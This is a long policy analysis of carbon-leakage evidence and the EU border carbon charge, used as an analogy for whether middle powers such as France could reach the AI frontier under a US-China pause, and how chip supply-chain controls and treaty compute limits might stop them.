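Production can move to countries that don't charge for emissions. If Europe charges its steelmakers for carbon dioxide and Algeria does not, European steel becomes more expensive, builders buy more from Algeria, and Algerian mills burn more fuel. This can happen quickly if existing mills abroad raise their output, or over decades if companies build their next mills there.

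Emissions can leak even if no factory moves, because a climate agreement can make fuel cheaper. If European power stations stop buying coal, its world price falls and power stations in Indonesia can afford to burn more.

Leakage can be negative when clean technology spreads and cuts emissions abroad. A company that develops a more efficient cement kiln because of European carbon costs may also install it in its Egyptian plants. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) describes another route. Carbon costs raise a multinational's prices everywhere, so its customers buy less and its plants outside Europe produce less. This happens when customers can give up the company's goods more easily than the company can shift production out of Europe.

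In the model, the balance between these effects depends on the carbon price. At a low price, companies do not invest in cleaner technology and respond only by moving a little production abroad. A higher price makes the investment worthwhile, and emissions can fall abroad too. At a very high price, so little production remains in Europe that the investment is no longer worthwhile, and leakage returns.

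### What the models predict

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies published between 2004 and 2012. The mean leakage rate was 14 per cent, falling to 6 per cent with a border adjustment, which charges imports for the carbon dioxide released in making them. Part of that difference came from other assumptions in the studies; with those held constant, the border charge lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points.

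In most models of whole economies, some leakage remained even with the charge. Branger and Quirion think the most likely reason is the fuel channel, since a charge on imported steel doesn't stop an outsider from burning cheaper coal at home. Models of single industries usually leave out fuel prices, and in those models the charge could eliminate leakage.

Expanding the group of countries cutting emissions from Europe (15 per cent of world emissions) to most industrialised countries plus China (71 per cent) lowered the predicted leakage rate by about 7 percentage points. But the margins of error were wide. For a 20 per cent cut by the larger group without a border charge, Branger and Quirion's equation gives a leakage rate of 10 per cent, with a range from minus 3 to 22 per cent.

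The individual leakage estimates without a border charge ranged from 2 to 41 per cent. Some of the spread comes from different assumptions about how readily buyers would switch between countries' goods, but about half of it remained unexplained. A 2005 model of the Kyoto Protocol produced a leakage rate of 130 per cent, which would mean that the agreement raised world emissions.

### Imports under Kyoto

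In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) made the first after-the-fact evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol. They calculated the carbon dioxide released in making the goods that 40 countries traded with one another in 12 industries between 1995 and 2007. They then tested whether these emissions changed when the importer had a Kyoto limit and the exporter did not. Because countries that accepted limits might already have been moving away from heavy industry, they controlled for anything that affected a country's trade as a whole in a given year.

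Countries with emissions limits imported about 8 per cent more embodied carbon from countries without limits than they otherwise would have, and those imports were about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. At least five industries showed leakage, including basic metals and paper, while textiles and wood products seemed unaffected.

The 8 per cent is the rise in carbon embodied in imports from outsiders, whereas a leakage rate divides that rise, in tonnes, by the emissions cut at home. Suppose a hypothetical country's imports from outsiders embody 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so that an 8 per cent rise adds 4 million. Its leakage rate through trade would be 20 per cent if it cut 20 million tonnes at home, and 10 per cent if it cut 40 million.

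A later analysis by Felbermayr (2018) is less encouraging. It compares a country's territorial emissions, which are released within its borders, with its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from producing everything its residents consume, including imports. Kyoto reduced territorial emissions but had no detectable effect on carbon footprints. Taken literally, this means that emissions from imports offset roughly all of the domestic cuts, though failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence than measuring an effect of zero. Trade data also miss leakage through fuel markets, so they cannot measure Kyoto's total leakage.

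### Companies under the EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), which began in 2005, caps emissions from about 14,000 power stations and industrial sites. Each site needs one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and companies can buy and sell allowances. Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) cites evidence that the system cut EU emissions by 14 to 16 per cent between 2005 and 2020, compared with what would have happened without it.

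Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for leakage where they thought it most likely, inside multinationals that already had plants in several regions. They used the regional emissions that 1,122 companies reported to investors between 2007 and 2014, and compared the 261 companies regulated by the ETS with the rest. If regulated companies were moving their emissions abroad, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen faster than it did for the other companies. It did not, even in the industries that the EU considered most at risk. Regulated companies also reduced their emissions outside Europe, which suggests negative leakage.

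The study rules out leakage rates above 14 per cent, which is also the average of the model estimates, so the two bodies of work conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The study also does not count sales that European companies lost to foreign rivals, which is the type of leakage in the Algerian steel example.

Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, examined trade flows by value and by embodied carbon and found no evidence that the EU Emissions Trading System had caused leakage. Colmer, Martin and colleagues compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones from 1996 to 2012. According to Mirova's *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, regulated companies cut their emissions by 14 per cent in the system's first phase and 16 per cent in its second, with no detectable loss of jobs or output.

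Investment data are less reassuring. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite an Italian study that found the ETS slightly raised the number of new foreign subsidiaries and had a larger effect on their production. A German study also found more investment abroad, mostly by a few companies with little heavy equipment to leave behind. *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border*, a column in World Commerce Review, also reports leakage in regulated industries that was "less negligible than previously identified".

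### Why observers found less than the models predicted

Carbon prices were low in the years that most of these studies cover. The average allowance price in the multinationals study was about €10 a tonne, too little to justify closing a steelworks. Prices have since been much higher, at about €80 in 2022 and 2023 and €65 in 2024, according to the European Commission.

Industry also paid for few of its allowances. According to Bruegel, the European Court of Auditors found that free allowances covered more than 90 per cent of industrial emissions. Until 2012 carbon-intensive industries received more free allowances than they used. A company could still profit by cutting emissions and selling the spare allowances, but it generally lost its free allowances if it closed the plant, which gave it a reason to stay. But industrial emissions fell by less than 9 per cent between 2013 and 2022, compared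 with nearly 30 per cent in the energy sector, which had to buy most of its allowances. The EU may therefore have kept factories from leaving partly by putting little pressure on them to cut emissions.

The models also count leakage that comparisons between companies cannot detect. If European restraint makes coal cheaper worldwide, regulated and unregulated companies both benefit, so the difference between them does not change. New plants also take years to build, so a study that ends in 2014 could miss investment decisions companies had already made.

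The German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt 2026) attributes the limited evidence of leakage to low carbon prices and protective measures, and notes that some recent studies find greater risks at higher prices. The ETS record is good evidence about the effects of a small carbon cost with generous compensation, but much weaker evidence about a cost of €75 that companies have to pay in full.

### How the EU border charge works

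The EU plans to make companies pay in full by 2034. As it withdraws free allowances, it is phasing in the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on imported iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers buy certificates, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide released in making the goods, according to *CBAM certificates and price* on Luxembourg's environment portal. The price follows the average at ETS auctions. For the first quarter of 2026 it was €75.36, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*.

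Suppose that making a tonne of imported steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. European mills receive free allowances up to a benchmark based on the cleanest plants, set at 1.4 tonnes for this example, and the EU withdraws 2.5 per cent of them in 2026. A European mill would therefore get 1.365 tonnes free. The importer gets the same deduction and pays for the remaining 0.635 tonnes, which costs €47.85 at €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Once free allowances have ended, the importer would pay for both tonnes, or €150.72 at the same price. If the foreign mill had already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the charge would fall by €20 to €130.72.

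Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. Goods imported since January 2026 incur a charge, but importers cannot pay it until sales of certificates for 2026 begin on 1 February 2027 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Evidence of the charge's effect on leakage therefore still comes from models. Lutz, Banning and Paroussos (2025) used two models of different design, and results from both suggest that an effective border charge would play a significant role in reducing the risk of leakage.

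The EU is already changing the scheme. A charge on steel alone encourages manufacturers to import finished parts instead, so on 1 December negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 products containing large amounts of steel or aluminium from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026) describes proposals from both the Commission and the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the ETS for more free allowances. If the EU adjusted the border charge to match, importers would pay less too.

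Europe's carbon charge on imports protects European producers only within Europe. A European steelmaker competing with an Algerian one in Brazil still bears carbon costs that its rival does not.

### How outside countries have responded

Turkey is the second-largest exporter of the covered goods to the EU by weight (Oral 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*). It has set up its own emissions trading system, and in November the EU listed that system among those whose costs importers may deduct (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). A government in this position has an incentive to price carbon itself, because the money then goes to its own treasury instead of Europe's.

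China also has a carbon market, but companies get most of their allowances free, so they can expect only small deductions from the CBAM charge. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) estimates that Chinese exporters would owe €1,385 million a year from 2034 if their goods were as carbon-intensive as the national average. They would recover some of that through higher prices in Europe, leaving a net cost of €935 million.

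Chinese steel exporters could avoid nearly all of the cost of Europe's carbon fees without reducing China's emissions. Europe takes only 0.8 per cent of China's flat steel, and China could supply most of that from its cleanest plants while selling the rest at home. Neder calculates that if exporters sent their lowest-carbon products to Europe, the fees would fall to €303 million and the exporters would gain €147 million overall. World emissions would hardly change, because the dirtier steel would go to other buyers.

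Other governments have objected to the charge. Russia opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and India argues that the charge is unfair to developing countries. Modelling results partly support this complaint. Branger and Quirion found that border charges shift part of the cost of climate policy to outsiders, and that world economic welfare, not counting any benefit to the climate, fell in the studies that reported it.

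### What carries over to AI

All three channels have counterparts in AI. Companies could move frontier training abroad as they might move steelmaking, and cheaper chips could help outsiders as cheaper coal does. Leakage could be negative if outsiders adopted safety methods developed during a pause, or no longer had new results to copy.

The methods used to measure carbon leakage partly apply to capability leakage. Felbermayr's carbon footprints are a precedent for counting the compute that the parties' companies use anywhere in the world, since a domestic count would miss training on rented chips overseas. The multinationals study's method could be used if AI companies had to report their compute by country. But that study averaged over 261 regulated companies, and so few companies train frontier models that one laboratory's decision to move could account for the entire effect.

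The fact that European manufacturers stayed put is weak evidence that AI companies would do the same under a pause. The manufacturers faced a modest, known carbon price and could respond by emitting slightly less. A pause would ban frontier training, which would cost a company built around it far more than €10 a tonne cost a steelmaker. Europe's power stations made large cuts without moving, but they have to be near their customers, while an AI model can serve users from another continent. Compute reallocation, which would give companies profitable work for their chips at home, is the closest AI counterpart to free allowances. The European experience suggests it could reduce relocation, but also that companies will lobby to keep such compensation.

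A border charge on AI services from non-party states would affect only developers that wanted American or Chinese customers. Those developers could avoid it as China could with steel, by selling a permitted model to the parties and a stronger one elsewhere. A government that wanted a frontier model for its own military or laboratories would not need to export anything, so the charge would not affect it.

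The parties to an AI agreement would have one large advantage over climate negotiators, because they could try to withhold from non-party states the advanced chips that frontier training needs in large numbers. Only a few companies can make these chips, whereas carbon dioxide comes from millions of furnaces, boilers and engines whose fuel is sold almost everywhere.

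## Which countries could reach the AI frontier if the United States and China held back?

France is the most plausible candidate. The French company Mistral released the strongest model from outside the United States and China in October 2026, though it scored less than half as high as a leading American model on general tests. South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have announced plans to buy far more chips than France has running, but none of them has a developer as advanced as Mistral. The other candidates have only some of what it takes to build a frontier model.

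### Where "a couple of years" comes from

Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years of a US-China halt. The only source they cite for this is Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, a page of charts from a company that tests AI models, which they consulted in October 2025. The charts compare the best models from each country and show roughly how long ago the leaders reached a third country's present score, but they contain no forecast. Scher and colleagues apparently took that gap as the time the third country would need to catch up, which is correct only if that country advances as fast as the leaders did.

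Mistral Large 4 is the best test of the estimate so far. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) placed it ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China, but behind models from four Chinese companies. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) accordingly ranked France third in the world.

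Third place is a long way behind. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reports that a preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index, which put it 64th among 225 models. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index in which 60 per cent of the tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), which AI agents wrote and no person checked before publication, reports that Mistral's score fell to 25 while that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) gives the finished model a similar score of 26. Other models with downloadable weights also lost 12 to 16 points, which suggests that public tests had made such models look closer to the frontier than they were.

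The gap in programming is smaller. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mistral reported a score of 41 per cent for Large 4, against 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). A preview version had scored 28 per cent three weeks earlier. The finished model tied with GLM-5.3, one of the best downloadable Chinese models. If China is four to eight months behind the United States, as the AI Futures Project estimates, France may be about a year behind in coding and further behind overall.

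Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, puts the gap at "a few months", according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Mensch was promoting a new model at the time, and the independent scores do not support a gap that short.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The owners of the other 29 per cent include Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers such as the American firm CoreWeave, and "sovereign AI" projects supported by governments outside the United States, so third states own only part of it.

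Figures by location are rougher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at about 5 per cent. It puts China's at about 11 per cent measured by electrical power, but only about 5 per cent measured by chip performance, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. By the end of the decade, the forecast expects the rest of the world outside the United States to reach about 11 per cent and the United States to hold just under 70 per cent.

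A data centre in a third state may also do little for that state's own developers. Nscale, a British company, has committed 200,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to Microsoft, about half of them in Texas. OpenAI is the main intended user of the first large data centre on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf states need American licences to import such chips. In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi site, and HUMAIN, its Saudi counterpart.

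American control over these sites would help an agreement only while Washington exercised it. If a pause stopped OpenAI from training new models, the data centers and chips in Abu Dhabi would still be there, and their Emirati owner would want another customer.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Researchers commonly measure compute in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Training typically achieves around 40 per cent of that speed. A run on 100,000 such chips for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, therefore takes

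100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The chips would cost $3.1 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s. They would need roughly 110 megawatts if they were as efficient as OpenAI's fleet. That fleet used 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Many governments could afford a run of this size.

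It would fall somewhat short of the frontier. American developers no longer publish the compute behind their best models, but outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Runs in 2026 were probably larger. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, which could have delivered 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. This is an upper limit for its fleet at the time, since OpenAI would not have put all of that compute into one model. The company planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026.

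The table applies the same formula to some large holdings. Most of the figures for third states come from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which lists clusters as of July. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip, including the GB300, counts as 2.5 H100s.

| Holder | H100 equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all uses, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 6.0 × 10^27 |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia, if it gets every chip announced | 1,500,000 | 5.2 × 10^27 |
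| South Korea's national programme, if completed | 650,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI, all uses, end of 2025 | 615,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Mistral's Bruno cluster, France | 34,500 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 25,000 | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany | 23,500 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| SoftBank, Japan | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Naver, South Korea | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| E2E Networks, India | 2,600 | 8.8 × 10^24 |

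None of the clusters already running in third states could match a 2025 frontier run in 100 days. But even the Indian one could reach almost nine times the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A country outside such a treaty could therefore exceed the treaty's limits long before it could threaten the leaders.

The Saudi and South Korean totals are mostly plans. Air Street Press counted Grace-Blackwell systems, the type that most of the largest projects use. In July, under 5 per cent of the chips in that count were running and about 80 per cent were only announced. The list also misses many private clusters, so a country could have more chips than the list shows.

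Mistral's own run was much smaller. Mistral says it used 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, and 商傳媒 reported that training took about two months. At 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. France is therefore about four years behind in the size of its training runs but much less far behind in results, mainly because better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given capability.

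Repeating a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole Bruno cluster for about 14 months. Mistral would also need chips for experiments, which took more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than final training runs did. But Mistral is expanding fast. Its previous flagship model used 3,000 H200 chips, equal to about 3,000 H100s. Its latest used the equivalent of 9,500 H100s, and Bruno has the equivalent of 34,500. OpenAI's fleet has grown at a similar rate, so Mistral has not closed the gap, but it would start to if the leaders froze their fleets.

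MIRI's estimate is therefore reasonable for France, although MIRI's source does not establish it. If Mistral is a year behind and would advance at half the leaders' former speed, it would catch up with a frozen frontier in two years. It would need one year at the leaders' full former speed and four years at a quarter of that speed. The scores and chip counts do not rule out any of these scenarios.

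### Money, power and people

Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation above €21 billion. That would roughly pay for the 100,000 H100s in the example, but it is less than a tenth of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Mistral has experienced people, since its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. France also has plentiful nuclear electricity, and Europe 2031 forecasts that the country will host more than a third of Europe's AI compute by 2031.

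South Korea could overtake France in hardware. Its programme for 260,000 Blackwell chips would give it more compute than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, but the plan divides them among the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Naver's planned share of 60,000 would be enough for the 100,000-chip example. In July, the Korean clusters in Air Street Press's list had only about 5,000 Blackwell chips running. Several Korean companies train their own models, and a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* named South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as notable contributors behind the two leaders.

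The Gulf states' main strengths are money and electricity. According to Europe 2031, Saudi Arabia has announced about 3.5 gigawatts of AI data centres and the Emirates 5 gigawatts. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi has released the Falcon series of language models, and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN develops an Arabic model called ALLaM. Neither country has shown that it can train a model near the frontier, and both would have to recruit many of the people needed to do it. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for frontier research.

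Britain has many strong AI researchers, but a large number work for Google DeepMind in London. Google owns the computers they use and would be subject to an American pause. The national supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has only about 5,400 chips comparable to H100s. Israel also has strong researchers and a developer of language models, AI21 Labs, but Air Street Press's published summary lists no Israeli cluster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, though both countries are small.

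Canada has announced two sites with a combined 3.6 gigawatts, and its main developer, Cohere, focuses on models for businesses. India has announced about 5 gigawatts, including a site that Google is building, but the one Indian cluster in Air Street Press's summary has only 1,024 chips. Japan has the capital, but its largest AI investor, SoftBank, has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. Germany has more compute running than most of these countries but no general-purpose developer at Mistral's level.

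### If middle powers pooled their resources

Several of these countries would have a much better chance if they worked together, because some have what others lack. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wants allied democracies to build frontier models jointly and puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. That is $125 billion a year, two and a half times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford it, but their finance ministries would have to commit the money before knowing whether the project would work.

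The clusters already running, which are the French, German, Japanese and South Korean ones in the table and a small one belonging to SK Telecom, together equal only about 105,000 H100s, just enough for the run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. But they are on two continents, and a training run needs very fast connections between chips, so the partners would probably have to build a new cluster. They would also have to agree on where to put it and take chips away from the companies and scientists now using them.

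Governments that pooled their resources in a joint project could catch up considerably faster during a pause. But the project would be hard to hide and would depend on chips from Nvidia, an American company. Most of the governments best able to join are American allies, which Washington could press to stay out.

### Why most middle powers have little reason to race

The Carnegie Endowment study *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes four possible futures for these countries, depending on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

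| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies have systems that others cannot copy, and the American government can restrict who uses them. This is the world where a middle power would gain most from having its own frontier model, but also where it has the least chance of building one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that its best option may be to control a part of the supply chain that the United States needs.

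If cheap models are nearly as good as the best, a country has little reason to spend billions building its own. If the gap is large but progress is slow, it has more time to catch up, but it can still bargain for access at a lower cost than building. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in using AI in their economies and governments. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in part of the supply chain or aligning with a superpower, among other strategies.

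In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe could benefit enormously from AI without developing the frontier technology itself, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu. Huxiu also reported that one of Mistral's customers had switched to Chinese models running on European servers and halved its costs.

A US-China pause would slow global AI progress, and cheaper models would narrow the gap with the frozen frontier. By Carnegie's reasoning, most middle powers would then do best to adopt existing models.

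### Whether a pause would create the reason

The contrary view is that a freeze would improve an outsider's odds enough to make racing worthwhile. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the best model also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. An outsider that overtook the frozen leaders could then gain that advantage.

European companies and officials have already objected to slowing down. When American developers called for a slowdown in September, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, called it an attempt to make "everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place" (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Germany's digital ministry said a halt was unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty. Mistral has no plans to slow down,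 and its co-founder Arthur Mensch described the American lead as "not extremely large" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

Another motive is fear of losing access. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic suspend foreign use of its two strongest models for nearly three weeks. Mistral told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare now ask above all for models that nobody can cut off. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief executive of DeepL, a German translation company, as saying "we need our own models". If the parties to an agreement restricted foreign use of their best models, more governments might decide that they need their own.

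These statements are weak evidence about what would happen under a treaty. They were responses to proposals from American companies, which competitors had an interest in rejecting and could reject without penalty. A country that defied both the United States and China could lose its supply of chips or its export markets. A pause would probably tempt France most, because it has a developer ready to continue. A country without one would first have to spend years building it, in the hope that the pause would last that long.

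### What holds each candidate back

| Candidate | Main strengths | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| France | Best model outside the two leaders, experienced researchers, nuclear power | Too few chips and too little capital for frontier research |
| South Korea | 260,000 chips planned, several developers | Most chips not yet running, and the plan splits them among five holders |
| Saudi Arabia | State capital, energy, up to 600,000 chips announced | American licences, few experienced researchers |
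| United Arab Emirates | State capital, 5-gigawatt campus, own models | American licences, and OpenAI as the main intended user of the first site |
| Germany | Two of Europe's larger clusters | No general-purpose developer at Mistral's level |
| Britain | Many frontier researchers | Many of them work for Google, and public compute is small |
| Japan | Capital, industrial companies | Few chips in large clusters, and its biggest AI investor backs OpenAI |
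| Canada | Electricity, researchers, Cohere | Large sites still only announced, and a developer focused on business models |
| India | Many engineers, about 5 gigawatts announced | Very little domestic compute running |
| Israel | Strong researchers | No known large cluster, small economy |
| A pooled group | Enough money, people and chips in total | Agreement on cost and location, dependence on Nvidia, American pressure |

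## Could control of chips keep outsiders behind?

Chip controls could keep most countries away from the AI frontier for years. France would be harder to hold back because it already has tens of thousands of advanced chips, and improved methods let the same chips do more each year. The controls would also need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. A US-China agreement would not bind these countries, but their companies carry out chipmaking steps that neither the US nor China could quickly replace.

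### Who controls each step

An AI chip begins as a design, usually from Nvidia. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the design's tiny circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough for the processor to work without delays. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory in one unit.

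| Step | Main suppliers | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other equipment and materials | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Taiwan |

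Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 per cent and think only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls items that have both civilian and nuclear uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

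The United States is strong in design and equipment and has one of the three memory makers. It also claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology under the foreign direct product rule, so it can already order TSMC to refuse a customer.

China has companies at most steps, but they are well behind. According to figures published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Huawei's latest AI chip lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's expected output in 2026 is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. TSMC makes most of the processors counted in the American figure at its plants in Taiwan.

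An outsider could turn to any supplier still free to sell to it. If Taiwan stayed out of the controls, a French or Emirati company could design its own processor and have TSMC make it. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would probably refuse to let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has not joined the treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

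South Korea is the non-party closest to having a complete supply chain. Samsung makes both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, and Korean start-ups design AI chips. But South Korea still buys its EUV machines from ASML. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply light-sensitive coatings for EUV lithography, and Japanese companies supply most of the coatings. Rapidus, backed by the Japanese government, plans to mass-produce advanced processors from 2027.

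The Netherlands would have a conflict of interest, because ASML became the largest shareholder in the French AI company Mistral when it invested €1.3 billion in 2025. EU export law also generally doesn't control sales of chipmaking equipment between member states, so a Dutch government that joined without other member states would need new powers to stop ASML from equipping a factory in France.

These governments could join the supply controls without limiting their own AI training, much as France joined the nuclear suppliers' group while outside the NPT. That would work for the Netherlands, which has no frontier developer, but it would work badly for South Korea, which could deny chips to others while using its own to catch up.

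### What the MIRI draft would require

Article V of the draft covers existing chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared sites open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips. Each party would register the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

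The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They think inspectors could probably find sites with 10,000 chips easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

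Article VI would require new chips to be tracked from the factory until they were installed in a declared cluster. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could normally sell AI chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a state might join, build factories and then leave. Parties would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to non-parties. The interwar naval treaties, by contrast, did not limit how many ships outsiders could order.

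Article VII requires continuous checks on how owners use the chips in declared clusters. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to confirm that the owner had described it correctly. If they still could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Only Article VI directly limits the chips available in non-party states. It would require authorisation to sell outsiders any chip made on a process of 28 nanometres or better, even if the chip had nothing to do with AI. That includes the processors in most phones and computers, so the parties would have to license a huge volume of ordinary trade or exempt much of it. The ban on equipment sales would also hurt the parties if Taiwan or South Korea stayed outside, because American companies could no longer equip the plants that make American chips.

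Belfield's milder proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement, would let a country import advanced chips if international inspectors had certified its AI regulation. It would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, and later add random audits. Because the agreement would control only imports, a country that already had enough chips could ignore it.

### How fast a compute limit erodes

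If better methods divide the compute needed by r each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will fit under a limit of L after

ln(C/L) / ln r

years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. With r = 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would need only 10^24 after ln 100 / ln 3, or 4.2 years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would erode in the same way. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to one after two and a half years.

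Scher and colleagues took the threefold figure from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online analysis from February 2026, lists three similar estimates, of about three to four times a year. The safety report gives a range of two to six. Epoch AI's best guess in February was much higher, at ten times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Epoch tried to account for post-training, the later stage that produces reasoning models, which older estimates mostly leave out.

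MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a median of 16 times a year across those levels, and by a weighted average of 60 times. These figures are the most relevant to outsiders because they measure how much less compute later developers needed to match existing results. But those developers could learn from the leaders' newest models, and a freeze would prevent that.

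| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP can replace 10^26 | Years if progress runs at half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
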